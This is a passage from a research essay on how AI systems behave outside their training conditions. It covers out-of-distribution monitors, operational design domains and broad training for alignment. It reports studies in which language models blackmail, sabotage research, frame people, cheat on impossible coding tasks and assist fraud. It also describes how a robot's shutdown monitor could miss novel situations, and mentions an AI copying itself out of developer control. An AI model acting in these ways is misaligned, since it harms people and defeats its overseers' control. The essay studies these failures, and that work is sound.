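| Odd numbers | Infinitely many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No | No | No |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule will choose the odd numbers and then accept numbers with hundreds of digits that are nothing like the examples. A conservative learner looks for a fairly simple rule that accepts as little as possible, such as the primes from 3 to 19. A rule that accepts only the examples themselves is too narrow to be useful, because it can never accept anything new.

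Arbital applies this to the "burrito problem" of getting a powerful AI to make a burrito that is safe to eat. People show the AI five burritos and five other things. The simplest concept that separates them probably does not involve poison, because none of the ten examples was poisonous. People could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it as bad, but the AI might then use ricin, and if they ruled that out too, a radioactive isotope. A conservative concept might exclude all of these, since the five good burritos contained none of them.

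One commenter thought that this was just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives, which are inputs it accepts but should reject. The reply was that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. The table of numbers supports this reply, because none of its four rules produces a false positive on the examples, so a penalty on those errors can't distinguish between them. The learner needs a separate criterion that favours rules that accept less.

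A conservative concept also has to classify objects themselves, not just images of them, because two burritos can look identical when only one is poisonous. Arbital therefore proposes that the AI draw its boundary around the causes of the images it has seen. That requires an accurate model of those causes, and a system whose understanding is in doubt may not have one.

The same idea can apply to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build molecular machines to assemble it. If every good plan contained a strange step, the planner could ask a person to approve that step.

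It is unclear how much safety this would add. Arbital discusses an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. It might fill the world with microscopic smiling faces if its concept of a smile is simple, whereas a conservative concept might lead it only to give people existing drugs such as heroin, which is less bad but still far from what anyone wanted. Arbital also warns that a powerful search for the best option inside a narrow concept may find a strange and dangerous option that the concept happens to include.

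### Noticing that the examples fit several concepts

A system could notice that several concepts fit and ask which one people meant, instead of choosing the narrowest. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses an old fable to illustrate the problem, in which a network was trained to find tanks hidden in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A person looking through the photographs might have noticed both patterns and asked about them.

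A system that can ask questions will not necessarily ask the one that would expose its mistake. Many learning programs ask about borderline cases to find exactly where a concept ends. If the tank network has learned to detect brightness instead of tanks, its borderline cases are images of random dots that are neither bright nor dark. The user answers "no tank" each time, so the network learns that tanks appear only in very bright pictures, which makes the wrong concept more precise. It would have been better to ask about a tank on a cloudy day.

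Arbital lists some ways that a system might find this question. After it has learned one concept, its makers could block that concept and see whether training produces a different one that also fits. They could also have the system generate new examples of its concept and check whether a second network can tell them from the real ones. Fields of bright dots look nothing like photographs of tanks, so the second network could easily tell them apart, which would show that the concept had missed something.

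Either method might have helped with the European sign detector. If training could produce one rule that relied on the octagon and another that relied on the word STOP, the system could send its makers an image of a red octagon with a Chinese character on it to label. In CoinRun, the query could have been a level with the coin in the middle. This is close to KWIK learning, where disagreement between hypotheses triggers a "don't know", but a KWIK learner waits for an input that causes disagreement, while this system would search for one beforehand.

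A commenter on the article argued that a fairly sophisticated system could already predict what people would say about both classifications, so the difficulty was getting it to care. This seems fair for today's large models, which could probably suggest sunshine as an explanation if shown the tank photographs. The reply was that an AI still learning what "user" means, or what the user wants, cannot assume it has already solved this problem.

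### An argument about shutting robots down

The online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* considered a more practical proposal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had written that a network trained in the usual way can behave intelligently only when it uses parts that were active in training. The questioner wondered whether a system too far from its training data to pursue the right goal would therefore be too incompetent to do much harm. If so, nobody would need to detect unfamiliar situations, because the system would fail in them. The questioner asked for counterexamples, such as a soldier robot that defects in a strange environment but can still fight.

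Several respondents rejected the conjecture. One accepted that the same machinery has to operate in training and in use, but saw no reason for it to keep aiming at the same goal. Another pointed out that a model relies on many abstractions, and those that keep its goals right may fail sooner than those that keep it competent. This had already happened on a small scale in CoinRun, where the program still jumped skilfully over obstacles but went past the coin.

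One participant had what he or she called a simple solution, which was to shut the system down whenever it left its training distribution. An autoencoder would detect this. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder E squeezes an input x into a few numbers, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the input from them. Training on normal inputs teaches the pair to rebuild those well. The robot stops if the part that it fails to rebuild is too large:

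‖x − D(E(x))‖² > threshold.

The participant imagined an Atlas humanoid robot working in a factory. It drops a part, goes to fetch it, and opens an emergency exit. Its cameras now show daylight, sky and nearby buildings. An autoencoder that has learned only factory scenes cannot reconstruct this view, so a simpler controller takes over and brings the robot to a controlled stop.

A critic replied that autoencoders may also generalize beyond their training data. For example, suppose the robot sees only two numbers, the brightness of the floor and of the wall, and the factory lamps always make them equal. The encoder can then store their average, and the decoder can use it for both. If the door opens and the readings are 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.7 and the squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, which might be enough to stop the robot. But if someone installs lamps ten times brighter, giving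 readings of 4 and 4, the error is zero, even though the scene is far outside the training data.

False alarms are also possible. Suppose the robot can face any direction, and the encoder has to store the direction as one number. The encoder must cut the circle somewhere, and the decoder will do badly near the cut even though the robot often faces that way.

The critic's own example was a new factory machine that runs on AI. The robot has never worked alongside another AI, so it may pursue the wrong goal there. But the new machine may look and move enough like the old ones to compress well, and then the robot would carry on. Making the compressed code very small would not solve this. Training examples might then cover every region of the code, but the network could still put a new situation in a different region from the one people would choose. The critic took adversarial examples, inputs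 altered slightly so that a network misreads them, as evidence that networks do not sort situations the way people do.

For this reason the critic suspected that "off-distribution" was not quite the right concept. I agree, and KWIK learning suggests a better one, which is whether the training examples determine how the robot should behave around the new machine. We cannot tell that from a small reconstruction error.

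The first participant then added another check, in which the robot would predict what its sensors would show over the next few frames and a separate process would compare the predictions with what happened. Where several outcomes were possible, as with a coin toss, the robot would predict a probability for each. A car could predict the risk of collision at every point in the space around it. If the errors added up to much more than they had in simulation, the machine would stop.

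The participant was unsure how to add up the errors, but quality-control engineers have a standard method. They keep a running total S, add each new error e, subtract an allowance c for normal error, and never let the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − c).

Suppose the normal error is 1 per frame, the allowance is 1.5, and the system stops when the running total S exceeds 10. One bad frame has little effect, because the total soon falls back. If an unfamiliar machine raises the error to 3.5, the total grows by 2 per frame and passes 10 on the sixth. At ten frames a second that takes 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres.

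Monitoring prediction errors is an improvement because it can catch a situation that looks normal but develops in an unexpected way. It would not catch the failure in CoinRun, where the program had learned the wrong goal. A program could predict every frame correctly, including the coin sliding past, and still be heading for the wrong place.

The participant also wanted to add the surprising episodes to the training data, so that the robots would stop less often. But the robots could then freeze at the factory door, learn from what they saw there, restart, and get a little further each time until they were outside. The participant therefore wanted people to authorize each update, which would put them back in charge of deciding where the domain ends.

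## The view that the limits must be found in the model itself

Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, distrust domains written in terms of roads, weather and signs, because a neural network works on arrays of numbers. Fog and rain make driving hard for people, but they don't necessarily make an image hard for a network to classify. A network may classify images correctly in both and still fail on something that would not trouble any driver. Ryan and McDermid give the example of a photograph of street art on a building, which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus.

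Safety engineers took the written domain over from physical machinery, where it works well. A manufacturer can design a machine for a range of temperatures, with restrictions in high humidity, and simple sensors show when it has left that range. A human operator also understands the conditions about as well as the designers do, and can step in. Ryan and McDermid argue that a learned system has neither advantage. They also think adding detail to the written domain may not be worth the effort and may make people overconfident.

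Engineers would still use a written domain to design and train the model. They would then examine the finished model to find its actual operating domain, revise the written description to match, and build the monitor around the revised version. If they found that a shuttle's camera network often missed cyclists towing trailers, they would first ask whether another part of the shuttle, such as a radar, could cover this gap. They would retrain the network only if the gap was dangerous and nothing else could deal with it.

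The proposal comes in a short position paper without experiments, and Ryan and McDermid write that they are unsure how feasible it is. They leave open how to interrogate a model, which is the hardest part.

### The set of inputs a model gets right

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give a formal definition of a model's actual limits. Let X be the set of possible inputs, f the model, and Ω(x) the right answer to input x. The model scope is

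D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

Dario and colleagues describe it as the inputs on which the model is "acceptably accurate", which allows answers that are close enough. For a model that outputs a number, the condition becomes |f(x) − Ω(x)| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest acceptable error.

A perfect monitor would accept every input in D_f, the set of inputs the model gets right, and reject all others. For a yes-or-no task, building one is at least as hard as the task itself, because the system could reverse the model's answer on every rejected input and always be right. Engineers can use labelled examples to measure how much of D_f a real monitor captures, but for a new input they can only estimate whether the model is right.

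The definition does avoid the vagueness of "resembling the training data". Guérin and colleagues brightened the small photographs of CIFAR-10 by increasing amounts. Their network correctly classified 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. It is unclear where in this series the images stop resembling the training data. A monitor that rejected every image at double brightness would discard about four right answers for each error it caught, while one that accepted all the original images would let through the 6.3% that the network got wrong.

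The model scope may also be irregular. Ryan and McDermid mention the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's software kept reclassifying her and lost track of her path each time. A model can therefore move in and out of its scope within seconds while the scene stays much the same, so engineers would also have to decide how long a lapse they can tolerate.

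A monitor can check any of the three sets, and each choice leaves something out:

| Set | What the monitor checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether the situation meets the written conditions, such as daylight | Errors that the model makes while all the conditions hold |
| Training distribution | Whether the input resembles the training data | Errors on familiar inputs; it also rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right |
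| Model scope | Whether this particular model is likely to be right about the input | Errors that the monitor fails to predict, and dangers that have nothing to do with the model |

The last entry is why a scope monitor cannot replace the written domain. A sign detector may read every sign correctly on an icy road where the car's brakes do not work well enough. Dario and colleagues therefore treat the three kinds of monitor as complementary.

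### Deriving operating conditions from data

Some engineers have tried to derive the operating conditions from data rather than from a list written by experts. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) did early work on this for aircraft in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) have since developed a procedure that sets the boundary automatically, in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They point out that experts can often give a range for each parameter but can rarely specify in advance how the parameters depend on each other.

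One of their test cases is a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Four numbers describe each situation: the difference in height, the pilot's own rate of climb, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice.

The procedure starts with recorded situations that people accept as part of the domain. It sets some of them aside at random for the last step. It then merges any remaining records that differ by less than the instruments can detect, so that repeated records of one situation don't count as evidence about many.

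The N records that remain are called anchors. The procedure rescales the parameters to a common range, measures the distance from each anchor to its nearest neighbour, and uses the median of these distances as its unit of length. It then places a bell-shaped bump on every anchor:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²).

Here xₖ is the value of parameter k in a new situation, xᵢₖ is its value at anchor i, and wᵢₖ is the width of the bump in that direction. The bump is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. Its width is at most √(ln N) times the median distance, or about 3.7 times for the N = 622,110 anchors in this test case. Anchors with close neighbours get wide bumps that merge, while isolated anchors get narrow ones and add little to the domain.

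Next, the procedure combines the bumps into a single score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

If two anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

People may also supply situations they know to be outside the domain. If any of these scores above a set limit, such as 0.01, the procedure takes the highest-scoring one and narrows the bump that contributes most to its score. It repeats this until they all score below the limit.

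The last step is to choose a cut-off score. The user decides what share of valid situations the system may wrongly reject, and the procedure scores the records it set aside at the start. If there are 99 records and the user allows 10%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. The system counts as inside its domain whenever its current situation scores at least that high.

Christensen and colleagues knew the intended limits of the collision-avoidance system, so they could check the result on a million test situations. With the cut-off set for 10%, over 99% of the situations the procedure accepted were inside those limits, compared with 79% of all test situations. But the procedure accepted only 59% of the situations inside the limits, and only 46% in a similar test with a system that steers aircraft left or right. The 10% allowance holds only for new situations that resemble the recorded ones,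 and the records don't cover large parts of the permitted range.

The procedure is good at leaving holes in a domain. In another test, the team excluded situations in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in height and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. A common alternative, which draws the smallest shape without dents around the remaining records, wrongly accepted 55% of test situations from the excluded region. The new procedure accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when given examples from the region.

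This is useful for finding where the records are dense, but Christensen and colleagues state that it does not show which conditions are safe. A dangerous situation that occurs often in the records ends up well inside the domain. The procedure also does not use the trained model's answers, so its boundary is closer to the training distribution than to the model scope, and the procedure meets only part of Ryan and McDermid's demand. It avoids an expert's assumptions about which conditions matter together, but someone still has to choose the parameters.

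One remedy would be to use as anchors only the situations that the model handled correctly, and to supply its failures as examples from outside the domain. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even training data often contain inputs that the model gets wrong, and Guérin and colleagues found that removing these produces better monitors. The remedy would still exclude only situations close to failures that somebody had observed.

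### Using the model's own errors

Engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA use a model's performance to help set its domain. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff, since helicopters have no on-board sensor to measure it. The network uses 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, and the domain begins as a permitted range for each one. The engineers can then cut out areas where they have too little data or where the model performs badly, using simple rules that combine limits on several parameters. These rules are fairly easy to write because each input is a named physical quantity. Nobody could write useful rules of this kind for a model whose inputs are the brightness values of individual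 pixels.

In a camera system, engineers can relate the model's failures to conditions outside the model. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines the domain as the conditions under which using the learned component does not endanger the system. Its framework treats the model as a black box and learns a monitor that predicts from a series of observations whether the system is about to leave those conditions.

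Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine expert knowledge with simulation for a self-parking car. Experts work backwards from a possible accident, such as hitting a pedestrian, to conditions that might cause it, including fog, rain, lighting and speed. A decision tree, which learns a series of yes-or-no tests, then adjusts the limits to fit the simulated results.

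Some of the learned limits are strange. In certain light and fog, one rule forbids driving above about 44 km/h, while another permits it above 57 km/h if there is little rain. The first rule is probably missing its upper limit, in which case the car may drive at 40 km/h, may not drive at 50, and may drive again at 60. If Ryan and McDermid are right, a model's actual limits might be this strange. But a decision tree can also produce such a gap by fitting chance patterns in a small sample, and engineers would need more simulations at those speeds to tell which is the case.

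Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, found a clearer case of a model doing badly at something people find easy. They tested whether an image classifier could recognise a person in 202,599 portraits of celebrities. It classified 94.4% of the portraits correctly, but misclassified 69% of those showing women in hats. It often labelled images of people in hats as "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object.

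Their method uses a second network, CLIP, to label each picture with attributes from a list, such as hat, beard or age. It then looks for single attributes and pairs of attributes for which the classifier makes unusually many errors. CLIP's mistakes can hide a weakness in the classifier. If half of the pictures CLIP labels "hat" show no hat, and the classifier is wrong on 60% of pictures with hats and 4% of those without, the apparent error rate for hats is only 32%. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore checked 60 labels per attribute by hand and used the results to correct the error rates. For women in hats, the correction raised the estimated error rate from 38% to 61%, much closer to the true figure.

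The search found hats because "wearing a hat" was on the list. Other methods work without a list and group pictures by a network's internal representations, which might reveal weaknesses nobody has thought of. One of them, Spotlight, used the classifier's representations and found a group of 4,050 pictures with an error rate of about 92%. It gave no description of the group, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found it hard to tell from samples what set these pictures apart.

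### What the view needs in order to work

Ryan and McDermid acknowledge that their approach requires translating the model's internal representation into real-world conditions. This is the main obstacle, as Spotlight's result illustrates. Without a translation, engineers know that a weakness exists but not what data to collect or when to stop the car. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) translate some of a runway model's internal features into things people recognise, such as runway edges, but they consider a full account of such a network out of reach for now.

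The system must also be able to check the resulting condition on the road. A condition about hats, like the shuttle's limit on roadworks, would depend on a learned detector. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their procedure because each would need its own operational design domain.

Engineers must repeat this work whenever the model changes, because Guérin and colleagues define the scope for one set of weights. Two versions of a network can both be right 95% of the time and fail on entirely different inputs, so a monitor built around the old version's errors might miss all of the new ones. Valot and colleagues store their network's weights separately from the software, so that engineers can retrain it without changing the code. This makes updates easier, but the rules that excluded the old model's weak areas may no longer exclude the right ones. Ryan and McDermid want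 each update to change the actual domain as little as possible, because a large change could force engineers to redesign the safety measures around the model.

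## The view that training should be widened instead

A robot described in *SEVO* (2026) learned to pick up bottles in a room with a dark floor. It could also do this in unfamiliar rooms with dark floors, but it failed in a laboratory with a bright white floor. The team recorded 80 training episodes in the laboratory and trained a new version that could do the task there. They could instead have written floor brightness into the robot's specification and kept it out of the laboratory.

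Supporters of wider training think it is usually better than restricting the system. Floors, lamps, patients and cameras change often in ordinary use, and a system that stops at every change is of little use. Engineers have to find a model's limits again after each update, but they can reuse the training data that removed a limit. A boundary is also little help to a system that is already outside it. If snow starts halfway through the shuttle's route, the shuttle can reach the kerb safely only if its camera network still works in snow.

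### Adding the missing situations

*Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends different remedies for different gaps. A network that has learned that forks have tines and a handle should already recognise the four-tined fork in the lake. More photographs of three-tined forks under new lamps would not help it recognise the six-tined fork in the bay. Developers first have to decide whether objects with two tines and objects with six count as forks, and then add examples of both to the training set.

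Lighting and surface patterns don't affect the right answer, so a network should learn to ignore them if developers vary them at random. The essay's example is a flying robot from 2016 that trained only in simulation. Its makers varied the wall colours, lighting and furniture widely, which greatly improved its flight in real buildings.

Early work on CoinRun showed that a little widening can be enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the program ignored the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level taught the program to collect coins anywhere. Even this small change separated getting the coin from going right. But researchers had to know to vary the coin's position.

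Robots now provide some of the best evidence for widening. *π0.5* (2025) describes a system that tidies kitchens and bedrooms. Its developers trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct samples the same so that only the variety differed. They tested each version on tasks such as making a bed, in mock homes that were not in its training data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well as a control trained on data from the test homes.

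Training in many different homes was not enough on its own. Versions trained without data from other robots and the web did much worse, even when they had trained in the test homes. The system also improved more slowly on unfamiliar categories of object than on new objects from familiar categories, and it still had difficulty with unfamiliar drawer handles.

Wide training can restore the statistical guarantee lost under distribution shift, if developers treat each home, rather than each photograph, as one sample. If they draw homes at random from all those where the robot will work and hold some back for testing, a new customer's home comes from the same distribution as the test homes. The margin of error given by Hoeffding's inequality then depends on the number of test homes, however many tasks the robot attempts in each. With 104 test homes, the measured failure rate is within about 13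 percentage points of the true rate. A margin of 3 points would require about 2,050 test homes.

### Coverage or a better rule

A new kitchen has a lot in common with other kitchens. Photographs and drawings differ more, and many researchers believed that CLIP, the network trained on captioned web images, had learned to generalise from one to the other. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, checked whether it had simply seen a lot of drawings. They trained versions of CLIP on 57 million images each, with different numbers of "renditions" such as drawings and paintings:

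| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

More than half of the accuracy on renditions depended on having renditions in the training data. This is evidence against the idea that enough data of one kind will produce a rule that works everywhere. But adding renditions lowered accuracy on photographs by only about one percentage point, which is encouraging for developers who know what data is missing. Versions trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over.

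*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) had similarly mixed results. Training a video model on up to 500,000 examples raised its score from 0.412 to 0.760 on the kinds of task in the training set, and from 0.329 to 0.610 on other kinds. The model became much better at unfamiliar tasks, but the gap between the two scores grew from 0.083 to 0.150.

Adding training data can improve or worsen results on unfamiliar cases. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on many styles of picture helped a network with a style it had never seen. But a network that had seen sketches of some objects could do worse on sketches of other objects than a network that had seen no sketches. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) cites work by Sanyal and colleagues in which extra data improved results on familiar cases but worsened them on unfamiliar ones,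 because of wrong labels and irrelevant features.

### Broad training for good behaviour

*Broadening the training set for alignment* is mainly about values. A chatbot that has learned to be helpful in small tasks might meet a user who argues convincingly that it should copy itself out of its developer's control. The essay proposes training on many generated versions of such decisions instead of hoping that good behavior in chat will extend to them. It adds that this could fail if the training conflicts with everything else the system has learned, because a system that reasons well might eventually notice the conflict and discard the lesson.

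Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared narrow and broad training at Anthropic. Their tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these. Training it on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

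They then tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. These look much less like the test, but 3 million tokens (word fragments) of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the near copies. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

The variety of situations does not explain all of this. Claude had rewritten each reply in the advice data to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. In a separate experiment, the team found a small benefit from variety alone when it added varied instructions and unneeded software tools to ordinary chat training.

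Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report the largest test of this kind. At OpenAI, they replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model beat one trained with the same amount of computing on 44 of 53 evaluations, and by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Another model, whose extra conversations were all about health, did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks, one of the 19, rose from 0.14 to 0.40, though it still cheated often.

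The rewards mattered more than the conversations, since Jagadeesh and colleagues found no significant improvement when they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. The trained model also refused more often, 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations (up from 13.2%) and 2.7% in everyday chat (up from 1.5%). Refusals don't account for the gains, though, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only cases that neither model refused.

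Jagadeesh and colleagues are unsure how far these evaluations lie outside the training distribution. A false medical claim and a faked test result may both depend on the same tendency towards dishonesty. If so, moving from health to coding is a superficial change, because the training had already covered the important dimension.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a negative result. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on documents about AIs that behave badly. The first did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The two were about equal on chat tests, and neither differed from a model trained on no such documents when tested as agents. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's principles and stories about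 well-behaved AIs. The two teams used different models, documents and later training, and nobody has isolated which difference mattered. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that more diverse safety data helped models that monitor other models detect some unseen kinds of failure but not others.

### Extending a concept to new situations

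Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, wants systems that can extend a goal beyond their training data. According to the online collection *concept extrapolation key posts*, they need this ability because training data are always insufficient. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, on AXRP, he describes "model splintering", which happens when the features that define a goal stop making sense or stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation means extending the goal to situations where this has happened.

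Armstrong has a toy formalism for this. A world model consists of some features and a probability distribution over their values. One model of a gas has three features (pressure, volume and temperature), and the ideal gas law relates them. A more detailed model has atoms bouncing around. Let t be the translation that turns an arrangement of atoms w into a pressure, volume and temperature. One way to compare the models is to ask whether

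P_old(A) = P_new(t(w) ∈ A)

for every set A of values of the three old features. If this always holds, the new model only adds detail, and a goal stated in terms of temperature carries over as R_new(w) = R_old(t(w)). If the gas contains several types of atom, the ideal gas law may be slightly wrong, and the difference between the two sides measures how badly the old model fits.

A goal runs into trouble when the new model contains situations that the old one ruled out. In Armstrong's example, a system gets rewards for images of smiling people with the word "happy" on them, and none for unsmiling people with the word "sad". Later it learns that the words and the faces can come apart. With invented frequencies:

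| Image | Old model | New model | Reward if the face counts | Reward if the word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, "happy" | 50% | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| No smile, "sad" | 50% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| No smile, "happy" | 0% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Smile, "sad" | 0% | 10% | 1 | 0 |

Both rewards fit the training data. Armstrong wants the system to notice the new combinations and produce both candidates. Unlabelled data can keep the number of candidates manageable. Suppose each training image shows either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, but any curve in any of the digits would also separate the classes. Once the system sees unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it knows the top and bottom digits can differ, and it has no reason to consider each curve separately. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that an agent built on these ideas learned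 to pursue the coin in its new positions.

### Whether there is only one right extension

Sometimes there is clearly just one way to extend a concept to new cases. A car painted a new colour is still a car. But the everyday idea of temperature has been extended in at least two ways, to a quantity in physics and to a feeling studied by neuroscientists. Armstrong thinks extrapolation is easy in physics because the old concepts turned out to approximate simple underlying laws. He doubts that human values have a single hidden formula like this, and thinks experiments should determine the chances of extending them safely.

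When several extensions remain, Armstrong suggests combining them so that each has diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. If a system can divide 100 units of effort between making people smile (s) and printing "happy" (h), then log s + log h is highest at 50 each. The system wastes half its effort, but people still get much of what they wanted.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the extensions might be exact opposites. The data might be consistent with someone wanting a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. For a balance b, the combined score after that point is log b + log(1/b), which is zero whatever the balance is. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such reversals unless the person's behaviour hints at them, and called the combination a placeholder for a better method. The reply is sensible,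 but it relies on human judgement about which changes are relevant, and the system would need that judgement in exactly the situations where people have given it no examples.

Recent evidence suggests that examples of good behaviour do not alone determine which values a model learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that were first trained on documents about different written specifications, then given identical training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values. People may therefore be able to choose how a model extends its training to new cases by explaining the intended behaviour beforehand, which is easier than collecting examples of every case.

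### The reply from defenders of boundaries

Defenders of boundaries reply that broad training moves a system's limits and makes them harder to state. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, provide a very clear example. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to look at several points on a straight line and predict its height elsewhere. The slopes and intercepts in training lay between −1 and 1. These are the root-mean-square values, calculated from their figures:

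| Range of slopes and intercepts | Size of the right answer | Transformer's error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| −2 to 2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| −3 to 3 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| −5 to 5 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| −10 to 10 | 6.7 | 5.2 |

Least squares, the textbook method, gets every one of these lines exactly right. The transformer learned something that matched it almost perfectly within the training range, so tests there would have revealed nothing wrong. Widening the range changed the size of the errors but did not remove the pattern, partly because a final step in the network caps its output. This was a small network trained for one task, and a modern language model could avoid the problem by writing a program that runs least squares. The result still shows that excellent performance over a wide range doesn't establish that a system has learned the general rule.

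That range was easy to state, but nobody chose the range of a web-scale training set. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted 200 million web images into photographs and renditions, about a quarter remained ambiguous even at their more lenient setting. A company that trains on such data cannot easily list what it covers, let alone what it leaves out.

Widening training also makes tests less informative. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations like those in an evaluation can improve the results without making the model much better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. New failures also keep appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in leading models, including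 sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

None of this makes a narrow system safer once it encounters something new. The reply is strongest where a single error can kill and people can realistically keep the system inside a boundary. A household robot that sometimes fails to open a drawer needs a boundary much less.

### Training widely and using narrowly

Developers can combine the two approaches by training a system on more situations than they allow it to enter. The town shuttle could learn from snowy and night-time images while its specification still limited it to dry or lightly wet days. It would then have some ability to cope if the weather changed before it could stop. After more tests, its developers could expand the permitted domain, as robotaxi companies do when they add a city.

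Dario and colleagues instead trained their runway detector only on images from inside its written domain. The CLIP results suggest that training on images from outside the domain as well may do little harm. But a small network like the runway detector has less capacity to spare, so its makers would have to train it both ways and compare.

Wide training does not remove the need for a monitor at the boundary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found large errors in detecting foreign inputs, even with a network trained on internet-scale data. Developers also need to keep some whole kinds of situation out of training and use them for testing. If the shuttle learns from snow in five towns, developers can use snow in a sixth to test whether it copes with snow in general.

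The combination is a poor fit for Bounded AI, because Mateusz wants a drug-discovery system to be bad at persuasion, and broad training on human text would probably make it more persuasive. Extra training helps when the danger is mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but it can add to the danger when people are relying on the system's lack of ability.

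## Can a system tell from its training data that an input is foreign to it?

A monitor that compares new inputs with the training data must reject foreign (out-of-distribution) inputs after learning only from familiar (in-distribution) ones. An ordinary classifier, unlike the monitor, learns from examples of every category it has to name.

Computer scientists knew about this difficulty long before modern neural networks. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) treats out-of-distribution detection as a form of learning from positive examples only, and traces the theory to a 1987 paper by Natarajan. He remarked that if inputs may come from any distribution, any learning algorithm can be made to go wrong almost all the time. Later work has looked for assumptions that make the task possible.

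### A definition and a counterexample

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define what success would mean. Suppose a share α of the inputs that a system meets in use are foreign. The error of a rule h is then

R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h).

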